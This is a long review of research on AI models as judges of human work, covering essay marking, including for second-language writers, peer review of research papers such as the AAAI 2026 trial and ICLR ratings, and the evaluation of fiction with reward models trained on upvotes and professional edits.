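The company says that all the very large disagreements it has reviewed were human errors. In the largest, one of the two pieces was hard to read, and the AI's typed transcription showed that it was good. Two of the company's leaders add in *The black box of AI assessment* (Christodoulou and Wheadon, 2026) that some teachers had pressed the wrong button.

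These explanations are plausible, but they are weaker evidence for the AI than they seem. The company compared one teacher's choice with a score based on many AI choices. When a single choice contradicts such a score by two standard deviations, the single choice is usually wrong, whether a teacher or an AI made it. The company also has an interest in the result, so a review by outsiders who didn't know which choice was the AI's would be more convincing. The company acknowledges some smaller disagreements in which it thinks the AI was wrong, and expects to fix them by adjusting the prompt.

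According to Christodoulou and Wheadon, two teachers agree about 85 percent of the time on which piece of creative writing is better, only slightly more often than the AI agrees with a teacher (82 to 83 percent). But a perfect judge should agree with a teacher more often than another teacher does, as Uto points out for marks. If teachers are equally likely to make a mistake on every pair, 85 percent agreement means each is right about 92 percent of the time, and a perfect judge would agree with them that often. If teachers disagree only on pairs that are true toss-ups, a perfect judge would agree with them only 85 percent of the time. The AI's rate is below both figures, though only slightly if most disagreements are over toss-ups.

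Two further pieces of evidence do not depend on agreement with teachers. The AI's scores rose with pupils' age along a curve found in earlier research, and pupils' scores in one session predicted their scores in the next about as well with AI judges as with human ones. These results show that the AI was not scoring at random, but it could still have been largely measuring length, since older pupils write more and a pupil who writes a lot in one session will probably do so in the next.

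### Why the two pictures differ

The universities' results and the company's are on different scales, so the gap between a QWK of 0.33 and 83 percent agreement looks bigger than it is. A correlation can be converted into the share of pairs that two judges would put in the same order:

share of pairs in the same order = 1/2 + arcsin(correlation) / π

The formula assumes that both sets of marks follow a bell curve and that the pairs are chosen at random. By this estimate, the AI and the examiners would have put 73 percent of pairs in the same order at Cambridge, 67 percent at Nottingham and 62 percent at Manchester Metropolitan, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. The company's 83 percent is still clearly better, but the gap is smaller than it first appeared.

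Asking the AI to compare essays rather than mark them probably explains some of the remaining difference. No More Marking's experience suggests so, although its models may also have improved between its early and later trials. Comparison hides any tendency to bunch marks together or mark generously. But the universities' rank correlations also ignore the scale of the marks and were still low, so bunching can't be the whole explanation. The best test would be to have the same model both compare and mark the same essays. Schools also sometimes need marks under an exam board's own scheme, which comparison doesn't provide. No More Marking's *Double Marker* describes the company's pilot of a separate product for mock exams, with 14 schools in June and July 2026.

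A more important difference is how far apart the texts were in quality. The school project covered three year groups at 177 schools, so many random pairs will contain one piece that is obviously better. If the teachers' pairs were random and the scores followed a bell curve, about 21 percent of the pairs would have been within 15 points of each other. Those close pairs produced half of the disagreements, which implies that the AI agreed with the teacher on only about 59 percent of them, compared with about 89 percent of the rest. For pairs more than 80 points apart, agreement would have been above 98 percent.

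Teachers would also disagree with each other about many of the close pairs, so the AI's errors don't fully explain the 59 percent figure. But the overall figure of 83 percent depends heavily on easy decisions. The university essays came from 125 volunteers who had already been admitted to a psychology degree, so the essays probably differed less in quality, and many pairs would have been close. A narrow range of quality lowers a correlation even if the judge is just as good.

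The writing was different too. School writing projects typically give every pupil the same task, and the teachers were judging how well the pupils wrote. The psychology essays came from 50 modules, and a good mark required knowing the research and judging it well. An examiner who teaches the module knows what the lectures covered and which arguments are stale, but the AI had none of that information. Examiners on different modules may also apply different standards, which would lower agreement in a way that no AI could correct. Still, GPT-4 reached a correlation of 0.91 on physics essays using a detailed rubric, which suggests that subject knowledge need not be an obstacle.

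So the company's results are decent evidence for using AI to rank a large and varied group of pupils, with teachers checking a sample. They provide little evidence about whether an AI can tell a 68 from a 72 in a final-year psychology essay. OpRaise tested models on that decision, and they often failed.

### Too harsh or too generous?

Other studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether AI marks are too high or too low. Han and Zheng (2026) compared AutoMarkGPT with four human raters on 97 assignments and found that its marks were more consistent and generally higher. Kay and colleagues also mostly found higher marks. But Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, found that models marked grammar and spelling much more harshly than people did. Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, found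 that AI marks were too high for short or undeveloped essays and too low for long essays with small mistakes.

Compression can produce all of these results. Suppose an AI judge gives nearly every essay about 65. Its marks will look generous to a department whose average is 60 and harsh to one whose average is 70. In the collections that Mathew and colleagues used, people gave short essays low marks and long, developed essays high marks, so any judge that avoids both ends of the scale will overrate the short essays and underrate the long ones.

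Mathew and colleagues suggest another reason after reading the essays on which the models and human raters disagreed most. The models often gave weak essays credit for addressing the question, and they criticised excellent essays for spelling mistakes that human raters had overlooked. Every essay with the top human score contained at least one error that a grammar checker could detect. To separate this explanation from compression, researchers would need to compare essays with the same human mark but different lengths or numbers of errors.

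How a model is set up to mark essays can matter as much as which model is used. When Kay and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 Instant only the rubric and an essay, its average mark was 3.6 marks below the human average. When they put all 50 essays through a single chat with the same rubric, its average was 7.3 marks above. They aren't sure why, but suspect that the model's marking drifted upwards as the chat went on. Adding human marks, with or without the markers' feedback, left the averages roughly 2 to 5 marks too high.

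Opposite errors on different traits can also cancel out in the overall mark. Kucia and colleagues tested five models with publicly available weights, and Llama 3.1 70B came closest to the human raters. When the prompt included the full rubric, its average was 0.05 below the human average on nearly 25,000 American school essays scored from 1 to 6 overall, and its QWK was 0.60. When the prompt only named the traits, it marked essays by learners of English half a point too low out of 5 for language but 0.18 too high for content.

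That QWK of 0.60 is much higher than Mathew and colleagues found with GPT-3.5, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 mini and three Llama models on two sets of essays from the 2012 Hewlett competition. None of those models reached 0.30, while two human raters agreed at 0.72. One reason for the low scores is that QWK falls when a judge uses the scale differently from the human raters. Llama 3 had a correlation of 0.57 with the human marks on one set, so it ordered the essays much better than its QWK suggests. The essays and prompts also differed between the two studies. Newer models in their test were not consistently closer to the human marks than older ones from the same family, so a school that upgrades its model cannot assume that its marks will improve.

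The findings on length also differ between studies. In OpRaise, the AI's marks rose with length and the examiners' hardly did. On the American school essays, the correlation with length was 0.71 for the human marks and 0.47 for Llama's. This is probably because a 13-year-old who writes twice as much has usually developed the argument further, whereas university students often write to a word limit and have less to gain from extra words. Whether an AI is oversensitive to length therefore depends on how closely human marks follow length in the same set of essays.

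### Writers working in a second language

Second-language writers are the best-studied group, included in 31 of the 53 studies in Li and colleagues' synthesis that gave the writers' language background. Most of that work used models that are now several generations old. Of all 65 studies in the synthesis, 53 used essays in English, so much less is known about people learning to write in Arabic or German.

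An early comparison suggested that AI marks are less accurate for English learners. In 2023, *Can AI Provide Useful Holistic Essay Scoring?* tested the free version of ChatGPT on two collections of American school essays. Weighted kappas between its marks and the human marks were 0.40 and 0.43 for English learners, against 0.51 and 0.52 for other pupils. The human raters agreed with each other about equally well on both groups (0.81 and 0.82), so the learners' essays were not simply harder to mark. However, each collection had fewer than 100 essays by English learners, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

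Although ChatGPT agreed less with human markers on English learners' essays, its average mark for them was slightly higher than the human average, at 2.62 out of 6 compared with 2.47 in one collection and 2.90 compared with 2.82 in the other. It marked some learners too high and others too low.

When Kucia and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B for separate trait marks on 6,482 essays by English learners, it marked grammar and conventions (which include spelling and punctuation) about one point too low on a scale from 1 to 5. Its marks for cohesion, or how well the parts of an essay connect, were only 0.12 too low. Agreement with human marks, measured by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), was 0.57 for cohesion and 0.20 for grammar, so the model looks almost useless at judging grammar.

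Most of that difference arises because the model marks more harshly than teachers do, which QWK penalises. Based on the averages and spreads that Kucia and colleagues report, adding one point to every grammar mark would raise the QWK from 0.20 to roughly 0.49. A school could estimate such a correction from a small set of essays marked by its own teachers. In this collection, five essays were usually enough to detect that the model was too harsh, but estimating the size of the correction precisely would take more.

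AI models that haven't been trained on similar essays agree only modestly with human marks on essays by English learners. In Mathew and colleagues' test on essays by university students learning English, the best QWK for the overall mark was 0.34. In Uto's comparison, which used a different collection, a program trained on marked essays by English learners reached 0.69, so training on similar essays may improve agreement considerably for this group.

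The model may also have marked grammar harshly because Kucia and colleagues' prompt told it to act as an expert grader but did not mention that the writers were learners. It may therefore have applied the standard it would use for a native speaker, whereas human raters who know they are reading a learner's work tend to forgive mistakes that don't obscure the meaning. Telling the model more about the writer may not reliably solve this. When Mathew and colleagues added the student's school year to their prompt, agreement with the human marks improved in some cases but not in others.

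## Research papers: writing a useful review and ranking the work

Reviewers for journals and conferences usually list a research paper's faults and judge how good it is. Readers can check each fault against the paper, but the overall judgment is harder to check because it depends on how much each fault matters and how the paper compares with others. A strong paper can have more faults than a dull one. AI reviewers did well at finding faults in several large tests. Their scores also separate weak papers from acceptable ones fairly well, but there is little evidence that AI reviewers can pick out the best papers.

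### One AI review for every paper at AAAI

The largest trial took place at the AAAI 2026 conference, which reviewed papers between August and November 2025. The organisers gave each of the 22,977 papers in full review one clearly labelled AI review and at least two human ones (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). The AI review contained no score or recommendation and did not replace a human reviewer. Generating all the AI reviews took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper.

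The organisers' software had a model assess each paper in five stages: problem framing, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance. The model could search the web for related work and run code to check the mathematics. It then combined its findings into one review, criticised that review and revised it.

In a voluntary survey, authors and committee members submitted 2,009 responses about AI reviews and 3,825 about human ones. They rated how far they agreed with statements about a review on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews did better on six of the nine criteria. Their lead was largest for spotting technical errors (0.67 points), raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61) and suggesting improvements to the presentation (0.54). But respondents thought that AI reviews more often overemphasized minor issues (by 0.38 points) and more often contained technical errors of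 their own (by 0.22).

The respondents were volunteers and knew which reviews came from the AI, so their general opinion of AI may have affected their answers. Authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did, possibly because the AI reviews could not recommend rejection.

About 54 percent of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20 percent did not. Among committee members, 47 percent said the AI had found something a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, and 49 percent said it had overlooked something a human would probably have caught. Only 14 percent said the AI review had changed their view of the paper. The most common complaint in the written comments was that AI reviews misjudged a paper's novelty, significance and likely impact. People also complained that the reviews were nitpicky and too long.

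Biswas and colleagues then tested the system by having a language model plant 783 errors in papers accepted at the previous year's conference. Another model checked whether each review identified the planted error. The table shows the share of errors found by the full system and by a single prompt.

| Type of planted error | Single prompt | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Framing of the problem | 35% | 67% |
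| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Experiments | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All errors | 43% | 64% |

Errors about significance were the hardest to find. The stage that looked specifically for them found 53 percent, but the model left some of those out of the final review. This fits the survey complaints, since a reviewer who can't tell which faults matter may keep a small one and drop a large one. The test counted the planted errors that a review caught but not its false alarms, which favors a reviewer that lists many faults.

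### Claude against paid experts

AAAI had to recruit many less experienced reviewers for its 2026 conference. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared AI reviews with stronger human ones. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to write long, constructive reviews of draft papers before the authors submit them to a journal. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88 percent rated the review they received as high or very high quality. The comparison covered 124 manuscripts and 134 human reviews, because ten manuscripts had two reviews each.

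Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed every manuscript twice, first with the same instructions as the experts and no tools, then with a specially written prompt and web search. GPT-5.5 then compared the AI and human reviews of each paper in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times. The AI review won 132 of the 134 comparisons, and the other two had no consistent winner, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). Three former journal editors also compared pairs of reviews without knowing that one of each pair came from an AI. They chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments, according to Turner's *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (2026).

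King and Worthington also checked the reviews' claims about the manuscripts, using the AI reviews written without tools. They found that 57 of the AI's 1,039 claims were incorrect (5.5 percent), compared with 152 of the experts' 956 (15.9 percent). They counted a claim as incorrect only if the manuscript contained evidence against it, so the figures mostly measure how accurately a reviewer read the manuscript. For example, if an expert wrongly said that somebody had already published the main result, the mistake would not count unless the manuscript contradicted it.

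King and Worthington cite two other comparisons, which disagree. On 119 articles in the medical journal *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. On 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors who didn't know which reviews were AI-written rated those by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human ones on five of seven criteria. The comparisons used different models and journals, so it is hard to say which difference mattered.

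### Does an AI judge just prefer AI writing?

Claude's record of 132 wins and no losses would be less impressive if GPT-5.5, the judge, just liked Claude's writing style. AI judges can prefer text by other AI models, and they can overrate reviews that are fluent but generic. To address both problems, King and Worthington used a judge from a different company, compared reviews of similar length, and tested human reviews rewritten in the AI's style. The AI reviews kept their lead each time. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that GPT-5.5 still preferred the AI review in at least 132 pairs when it could also read the full manuscript.

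Using a judge from another company is the weakest of these checks, because models from different developers share many preferences and mistakes. Rewriting the human reviews is better because it removes differences in wording, but the judge may still prefer reviews that raise more points. That preference is a bias if the extra points are poor, so the check on incorrect claims matters too.

The editors' choices answer the objection most directly because no AI was involved in them. But by Dolan's account, the 30 judgments came from three editors and only ten pairs, so the sample is smaller than it sounds. The editors also had not read the manuscripts, as EconoTimes points out, so they could tell which review looked more helpful but not whether its criticisms were right. *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) relays a related doubt, that the editors may not have known the papers'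 fields well enough.

Even with those limits, a preference for AI text is unlikely to explain the whole result. People who did not know about the AI chose its reviews 87 percent of the time, while GPT-5.5 chose them 99 percent of the time. Such a preference could explain some or all of the difference.

Erz also objects that an AI came up with the criteria for comparing the reviews and that nobody checked them against criteria chosen by people. This matters more for the separate results on methods, framing and so on than for the overall result, because GPT-5.5 made the overall choice from the two reviews alone. A further objection is that nearly all the manuscripts were quantitative, so the study is a poor guide to reviewing work such as interview-based sociology.

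King and Worthington did not test whether the AI's advice improved the papers or whether AI should decide what a journal publishes. Under the rapidPeer instructions, reviewers are supposed to help the author and not dwell on whether the paper suits a particular journal, so the experts were not mainly trying to give a verdict.

### Checking criticisms one at a time

Comparing whole reviews doesn't show which criticisms are good. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more often significant and well supported by evidence.

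Differences between the studies may explain why this result seems to contradict King and Worthington, whose AI made far fewer incorrect claims than people did. The *Nature* study compared AI with the best human reviewer of each paper, which is a harder standard than the average expert. The scientists could also use their knowledge of the field, whereas King and Worthington relied on evidence in the manuscript. The models differed too. One of the AI reviewers in the *Nature* study ran on GPT-5.2 and matched or beat the top-rated human on 48.6 percent of papers, according to the project's page, *CMU Paper Reviewer*.

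The study also measured how much a second reviewer adds. An AI reviewer raised about as many of a given human reviewer's points as another human did (27.1 percent compared with 25.8 percent). About a quarter of the AI's points were unlike anything a human reviewer had said. An editor who already has one AI review would usually learn more from a person than from a second AI review, because on a separate measure two AI reviewers overlapped by 21.0 percent and two humans by only 3.1 percent.

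Reviews may also be better with fewer criticisms. The CMU tool averaged 4.7 points per review, with a precision (roughly, the share of points that hold up) of 95.5 percent. Two other public tools averaged 11.1 and 18.6 points, with precision of 59.8 and 57.6 percent. The comparison comes from the CMU tool's makers, but it is consistent with the complaints about long, nitpicking reviews at AAAI. However, a short review can leave out real faults.

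### Separating accepted papers from the best ones

At ICLR, the machine learning conference, a few accepted papers are presented as talks and most of the others as posters. The talks are meant to be the stronger papers, so they can be used to test whether an AI can recognise excellent work. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) used 100 talks, 100 posters and 100 rejected papers from ICLR 2026, matched by topic. Three models rated each paper without web search, on a scale with six possible ratings from 0 to 10. The table gives the median ratings.

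| Reviewer | Rejected | Poster | Talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 4 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |

All three models rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones, but only the human ratings were reliably higher for talks than for posters. The models also differed in how high their scores were. Gemini gave 16 rejected papers an 8, which on this scale means "accept, good paper", while Claude and GPT-5.4 rated the talks lower than people did. No model gave a 0 or a 10.

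The comparison favours the human reviewers, though. Conference organisers see the human ratings before they choose the talks, so those ratings will naturally be higher for talks than for posters. The human figure is also an average over several reviewers, so it can show smaller differences than a single AI rating in steps of two. And a different group might have chosen other talks, since the two NeurIPS committees of 2021 hardly agreed on which papers deserved a talk. A fairer test would compare each model with one human reviewer whose rating the organisers had not seen.

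*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (Georgantas, 2026) used a finer scale, a score from 0 to 100. The score comes from AIPR, a manuscript-reviewing tool that has a model mark a paper on five qualities and then combines the marks. Georgantas is affiliated with the tool, but fixed the hypotheses before comparing any scores with acceptance decisions. The study used 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, half of them rejected. In random pairs of one accepted and one rejected paper, GPT-5.4-mini gave the accepted paper the higher score 82 percent of the time. The larger GPT-5.4 did so 87 percent of the time on a subset of 100 papers.

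Georgantas divided the 300 papers into five bands by score. The published percentages imply these counts:

| AIPR score | Rejected | Poster | Talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44–63 | 53 | 4 | 2 |
| 64–66 | 40 | 10 | 2 |
| 67–69 | 25 | 22 | 9 |
| 70–71 | 17 | 23 | 9 |
| 72–81 | 15 | 41 | 28 |

The lowest band is nearly all rejected papers. The top band has the most talks, but mainly because it has the most accepted papers. Of the 69 accepted papers in the top band, 41 percent were talks, compared with 27 percent of the 81 accepted papers in the other bands. If the score did not separate talks from posters, both figures would be about 33 percent. The difference is in the expected direction but could be due to chance.

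Georgantas recommends using the score only to flag weak papers for a second look. Automatic rejection would be risky because six of the 150 accepted papers in the table fell into the lowest band. ICLR 2026 accepted more than 5,300 papers, so if the same share held across the conference, rejecting everything in that band would lose about 200 of them.

Most of the accuracy of AIPR's score comes from the model rather than the tool. When Georgantas used a one-paragraph prompt to ask GPT-5.4 to rate each paper's quality from 0 to 100, the accepted paper got the higher score 80 percent of the time. On a sample of 100, that is not clearly worse than AIPR's 87 percent. AIPR's instructions, which run to thousands of words, mainly made the score more consistent from run to run.

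### What an acceptance score responds to

A program can predict acceptance without judging the science. In *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement*, Yang and Wang (2026) built a simple classifier that scores a paper from its words and counts of features such as figures, tables, equations and citations. On 1,667 ICLR papers, it gave an accepted paper a higher score than a rejected one 70 percent of the time. A small language model trained on ICLR decisions did so 72 percent of the time. Counting equations cannot show whether a proof is correct, so an AI reviewer has to do much better than 70 percent on the same papers before its success suggests that it understood them. AIPR's higher figure of 82 percent is not directly comparable because it comes from a different sample with a larger share of talks.

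Yang and Wang also had another model rewrite single paragraphs to make them more convincing without changing any facts. The classifier and the small language model had ranked the original papers similarly, with a rank correlation of about 0.72, but they did not agree at all on which rewrites raised the score. The rewrites barely changed the scores, so the disagreement was over small differences. Still, an author who kept whichever version scored higher would have made different choices with each scorer, so scores that rank papers sensibly may be no help in revising one.

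People have already judged published articles, so researchers can compare an AI's judgments with theirs. *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (2025) argues for testing AI on papers with known publication outcomes and covers more than 1,000 in economics. *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research* uses GPT-5 Pro to score 59 papers on the criteria that human evaluators had already used for The Unjournal, which organises evaluations of research. However, a model may have come across a published paper, and what people said about it, during training. It could give a famous paper a high score because the paper is famous. For this reason, both tests on ICLR 2026 papers used models whose training data ended before the decisions came out.

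Georgantas points out a different weakness in an earlier test, which compared AI scores with an author's ratings of his own papers. An author knows the work better than anyone but isn't neutral about it. One person's ratings also can't show how much other experts would disagree.

### Choosing between research proposals

A proposal gives a judge less evidence than a paper, because the work has not yet produced results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, starting from human ones, so the test is only indirect evidence about judging human writing. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals.

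Before the researchers discussed the proposals, their preferences matched those of colleagues only 53 percent of the time, slightly above the 50 percent expected by chance. After they discussed them in pairs, they agreed 68 percent of the time on judgments they felt strongly confident about. Baig and colleagues then kept 92 pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They estimate that another expert would agree with the label in these clearer cases 77 percent of the time.

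The best model, Fable 5, matched 60 percent of the labels, and most of the others were close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. With only 92 pairs, each model's figure could easily be off by ten points, so the order of the models is unreliable, though the gap between Fable 5 and the experts is probably real. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents, so progress on other tasks had evidently not carried over to this one.

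Baig and colleagues found that models did worse on this test partly because they consistently rewarded something the experts ignored. Each proposal answered a question about AI safety, and judges were instructed not to focus on how well it did so. The models focused on this anyway when both proposals answered the same question. Removing the question from the prompt raised their accuracy on those pairs by 17 percentage points, although there were only 18 of them. On the 74 pairs with different questions, Fable 5 matched the experts 69 percent of the time. Part of its low overall score therefore came from using the wrong criterion, which may be easier to fix than poor judgment of research.

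In a discussion of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that the test was unfair to both the researchers and the models. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models could not search the web. More time might improve both sets of judgments. Fable 5 improved from 48 to 60 percent with more reasoning, but it was the only model to improve at both comparing proposals and scoring them one at a time.

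*TastyBench* tested models against later citations instead of experts' opinions. The models read summaries of papers and predicted which would gain citations fastest, and they did badly. The paper suggests that citations may be a flawed measure of good research, so the models may have failed partly because citation growth depends so much on fashion and publicity.

### Do AI reviewers reward novelty?

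The best evidence that AI reviewers struggle to judge novelty comes from AAAI, where novelty was part of the most common written complaint, even though the system could search for earlier work. But people who write comments are not a random sample, and the complaint also covered significance and impact, which a reviewer can misjudge even after recognizing that an idea is new.

AI reviewers do write about novelty. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez sorted the criticisms of ICLR papers into 14 themes, two of which concerned a lack of it. The AI reviewers were especially likely to complain that a paper compared its method with too few existing ones, while human reviewers more often raised the cost of running the method. Asking for another comparison is usually fair, but a reviewer can ask for one in nearly any paper without judging whether the idea is worth pursuing.

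In King and Worthington's study, GPT-5.5 compared AI reviews with experts' reviews in seven areas, and it also rated the AI reviews better on a paper's theory and ideas. That makes AI reviews useful to an author who wants to develop an idea. Nobody asked the AI to rank the papers, so we can't tell whether it would have given the most original ones the highest scores.

Building novelty into the score doesn't solve the problem either. AIPR's formula gives novelty 4 of its 11.5 points of weight, or about 35 percent, compared with 2 points for rigour. If the model mistakes an unfamiliar term for a new idea, the extra weight makes the error in the score larger.

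None of these studies isolates novelty. A direct test would need pairs of papers that experts consider equally rigorous and clear but not equally original, all written after the model's training data ended. The model would have web search to check what already exists, and should rate the more original paper higher. The difficult part would be getting reliable expert judgments of originality. The two NeurIPS committees of 2014 agreed little about which unusual papers might have a major impact, so the test would need many experts to judge each paper.

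## Fiction and other writing judged by taste

Careful readers can disagree about how good a story is without any of them being wrong. Researchers can therefore test an AI judge of fiction only by comparing its judgments with those of readers, and the result depends on which readers they choose.

AI judges do well on questions about a story that most people would answer the same way. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), people checked 100 AI-written stories for features such as completeness, genre and tone. They agreed with each other 91.6 percent of the time, and an AI judge agreed with them 89.9 percent of the time. Agreement is much weaker on whether a story is creative.

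### Two hundred stories and 115 readers

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) used 100 stories from WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write stories based on a short premise. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each wrote 20 stories from other premises on the forum. Then 115 people, from professors to readers with no academic background, rated stories from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities without knowing who had written them.

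The AI judge was Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model. It rated the same qualities and had no information about the authors either. The researchers asked about each quality in a separate conversation, so that a high mark for fluency could not influence the mark for originality. The table gives the average ratings for six of the qualities.

| Quality | Readers, human stories | Readers, AI stories | AI judge, human stories | AI judge, AI stories |
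|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

Readers thought the two sets of stories were about equally good. They gave the AI stories clearly higher marks only for authenticity and elaboration (how richly a story develops its idea). AI judges often prefer AI writing, and this one preferred the AI stories on all 11 qualities. It gave every AI story a perfect 5 on six qualities, including originality and creativity, so its marks on those qualities did not distinguish the best AI stories from the worst.

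For the human stories, the researchers compared the judge's ranking with the readers' ranking using Kendall's rank correlation. Without ties, this is the share of story pairs that both put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The correlation was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. If there were no ties, 0.31 would mean that the judge and the readers agreed on the order of about 66 percent of pairs, and 0.01 would mean that they agreed on about half, as expected by chance.

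The judge's creativity marks most closely followed elaboration, the quality closest to something countable, such as length or the amount of detail. They had no correlation with its marks for surprise, whereas readers' creativity marks were associated with novelty, originality and surprise. A high creativity mark from this judge is therefore a better sign of a detailed story than of a surprising one.

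The low correlations are partly due to noise in the human ratings, because each story had only 2.2 ratings on average. If one reader's ratings had a reliability of 0.2, the average of 2.2 readers would have a reliability of about 0.36, and even a perfect judge would reach an ordinary correlation of only 0.6. Translation may also have hidden some differences between the human and AI stories. About 91 percent of the readers were native Italian speakers, who could read the stories in Italian, and Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human-written stories into Italian. Neither problem explains the perfect marks for AI stories. But the study tested only one judge, and stronger models may do better.

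### Training a judge on upvotes

Developers can train a reward model on readers' choices instead of using a general model's scores. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) used upvotes from the same Reddit forum, pairing stories written for the same premise and treating the one with more upvotes as better.

Raw upvotes would have been misleading, because earlier stories have more time to collect them and longer stories tend to win. The researchers therefore kept a pair only if the winner appeared later than the loser and had clearly more upvotes. They also removed pairs until the longer story won about as often as the shorter one. This left 43,827 pairs from before 2023 for training and 2,480 later pairs for testing. When they did not balance the pairs for length, a small reward model strongly preferred the longer story in most pairs.

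The best reward model picked the more upvoted story 78 percent of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best of ten judges not trained for the task, at 73 percent, and two small open models scored 58 and 60 percent. A later reward model, described in *UniCreative* (2026), reached 80.7 percent in a comparison whose other figures match LitBench's. In October 2026, researchers were still using LitBench to test new reward models such as *EnGRICH* (2026).

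These results on human writing are hard to interpret without knowing how often a single reader would pick the more upvoted story. Fein and colleagues also tested their reward model on AI-written stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 premises, and the reward model picked the best and worst of each 64. When 46 online workers compared the two, they preferred the reward model's best story 57 percent of the time and its worst 41 percent. That gap is small for the two extremes of a large set, but stories by the same AI models may not differ much in quality, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on this test.

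A rubric seems to miss part of what wins upvotes. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) used AI to propose criteria for stories, such as whether the rhythm holds when read aloud. They then trained a model to combine the scores on up to 144 criteria. In random pairs of one popular and one less popular story, it scored the popular one higher about 67 percent of the time. A model that also learned directly from the stories and votes did so 79 percent of the time, but this fell towards 73 percent as the researchers removed the influence of features, such as topic, that can attract votes without making a story better.

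Two people read texts of several kinds that scored high with the vote-trained models but low on the criteria. They often noticed clear writing, a twist or a new idea. People can recognise all three, but a good twist is hard to describe in advance.

### Training a judge on professional edits

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, used a smaller and more expert source. Trained writers had edited 1,282 AI-written paragraphs and scored them before and after the edits. The researchers assumed each edited version was better than the original and trained their Writing Quality Reward Model on 1,000 of the pairs. They tested it on five collections, and the table shows how often each judge picked the text people had preferred.

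| Texts compared | Human judges | Reward model | o3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text and an AI version | Experts | 99.8% | 67.7% | 7.5% |
| Long stories, some by people | Experts | 80.6% | 85.4% | 56.2% |
| AI drafts and edited versions | Experts | 72.6% | 41.4% | 37.8% |
| Two human texts | Experts | 67.3% | 67.5% | 47.7% |
| Two AI texts | Crowd | 51.0% | 59.6% | 55.4% |
| Average of the five | | 74.3% | 64.3% | 40.9% |

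The reward model's higher average comes largely from the first and third rows, where it had to recognise the faults of AI writing. A program that only detects AI text, and doesn't measure quality, scored 100 percent on the first row. When people had written both texts, the reward model did no better than o3, or than GPT-4o with five examples in the prompt. So this test provides no evidence that training on edits helps a judge rank human writing.

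The researchers also asked nine professional writers to rank AI drafts and AI-edited versions of those drafts. The writers agreed with the reward model's order 66 percent of the time, and 72 percent of the time when its scores differed by more than a point. When the scores differed by half a point or less, an individual writer agreed only 55 percent of the time, so it makes sense to treat such scores as a tie.

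A harder test, *Beyond Correctness* (2025), used 1,800 pairs of AI-written texts in English and Chinese. The researchers screened out texts with errors, avoided large differences in length, and kept only pairs on which at least two of three trained annotators agreed. Four standard reward models averaged 52.7 percent accuracy and 14 untrained judges averaged 53.9 percent, both close to chance. Two of the reward models have identical English scores in seven of eight genres. This looks like a copying error, but leaving one out barely changes the average.

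One reward model that reasons before choosing scored 81.8 percent in English and 73.3 percent in Chinese. Two similar models scored 50 to 63 percent, and training a model to give reasons lowered its accuracy on LitBench from about 78 to 72 percent, so reasoning alone probably doesn't explain the first model's higher scores. The other judges' low scores suggest that much of their success elsewhere comes from pairs in which one text is clearly weaker.

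### Expert writers and ordinary readers

The reward model trained on experts' edits predicted the crowd's choices no better than chance. Noise in those choices could explain this, but experts and ordinary readers also disagree when they judge the same texts.

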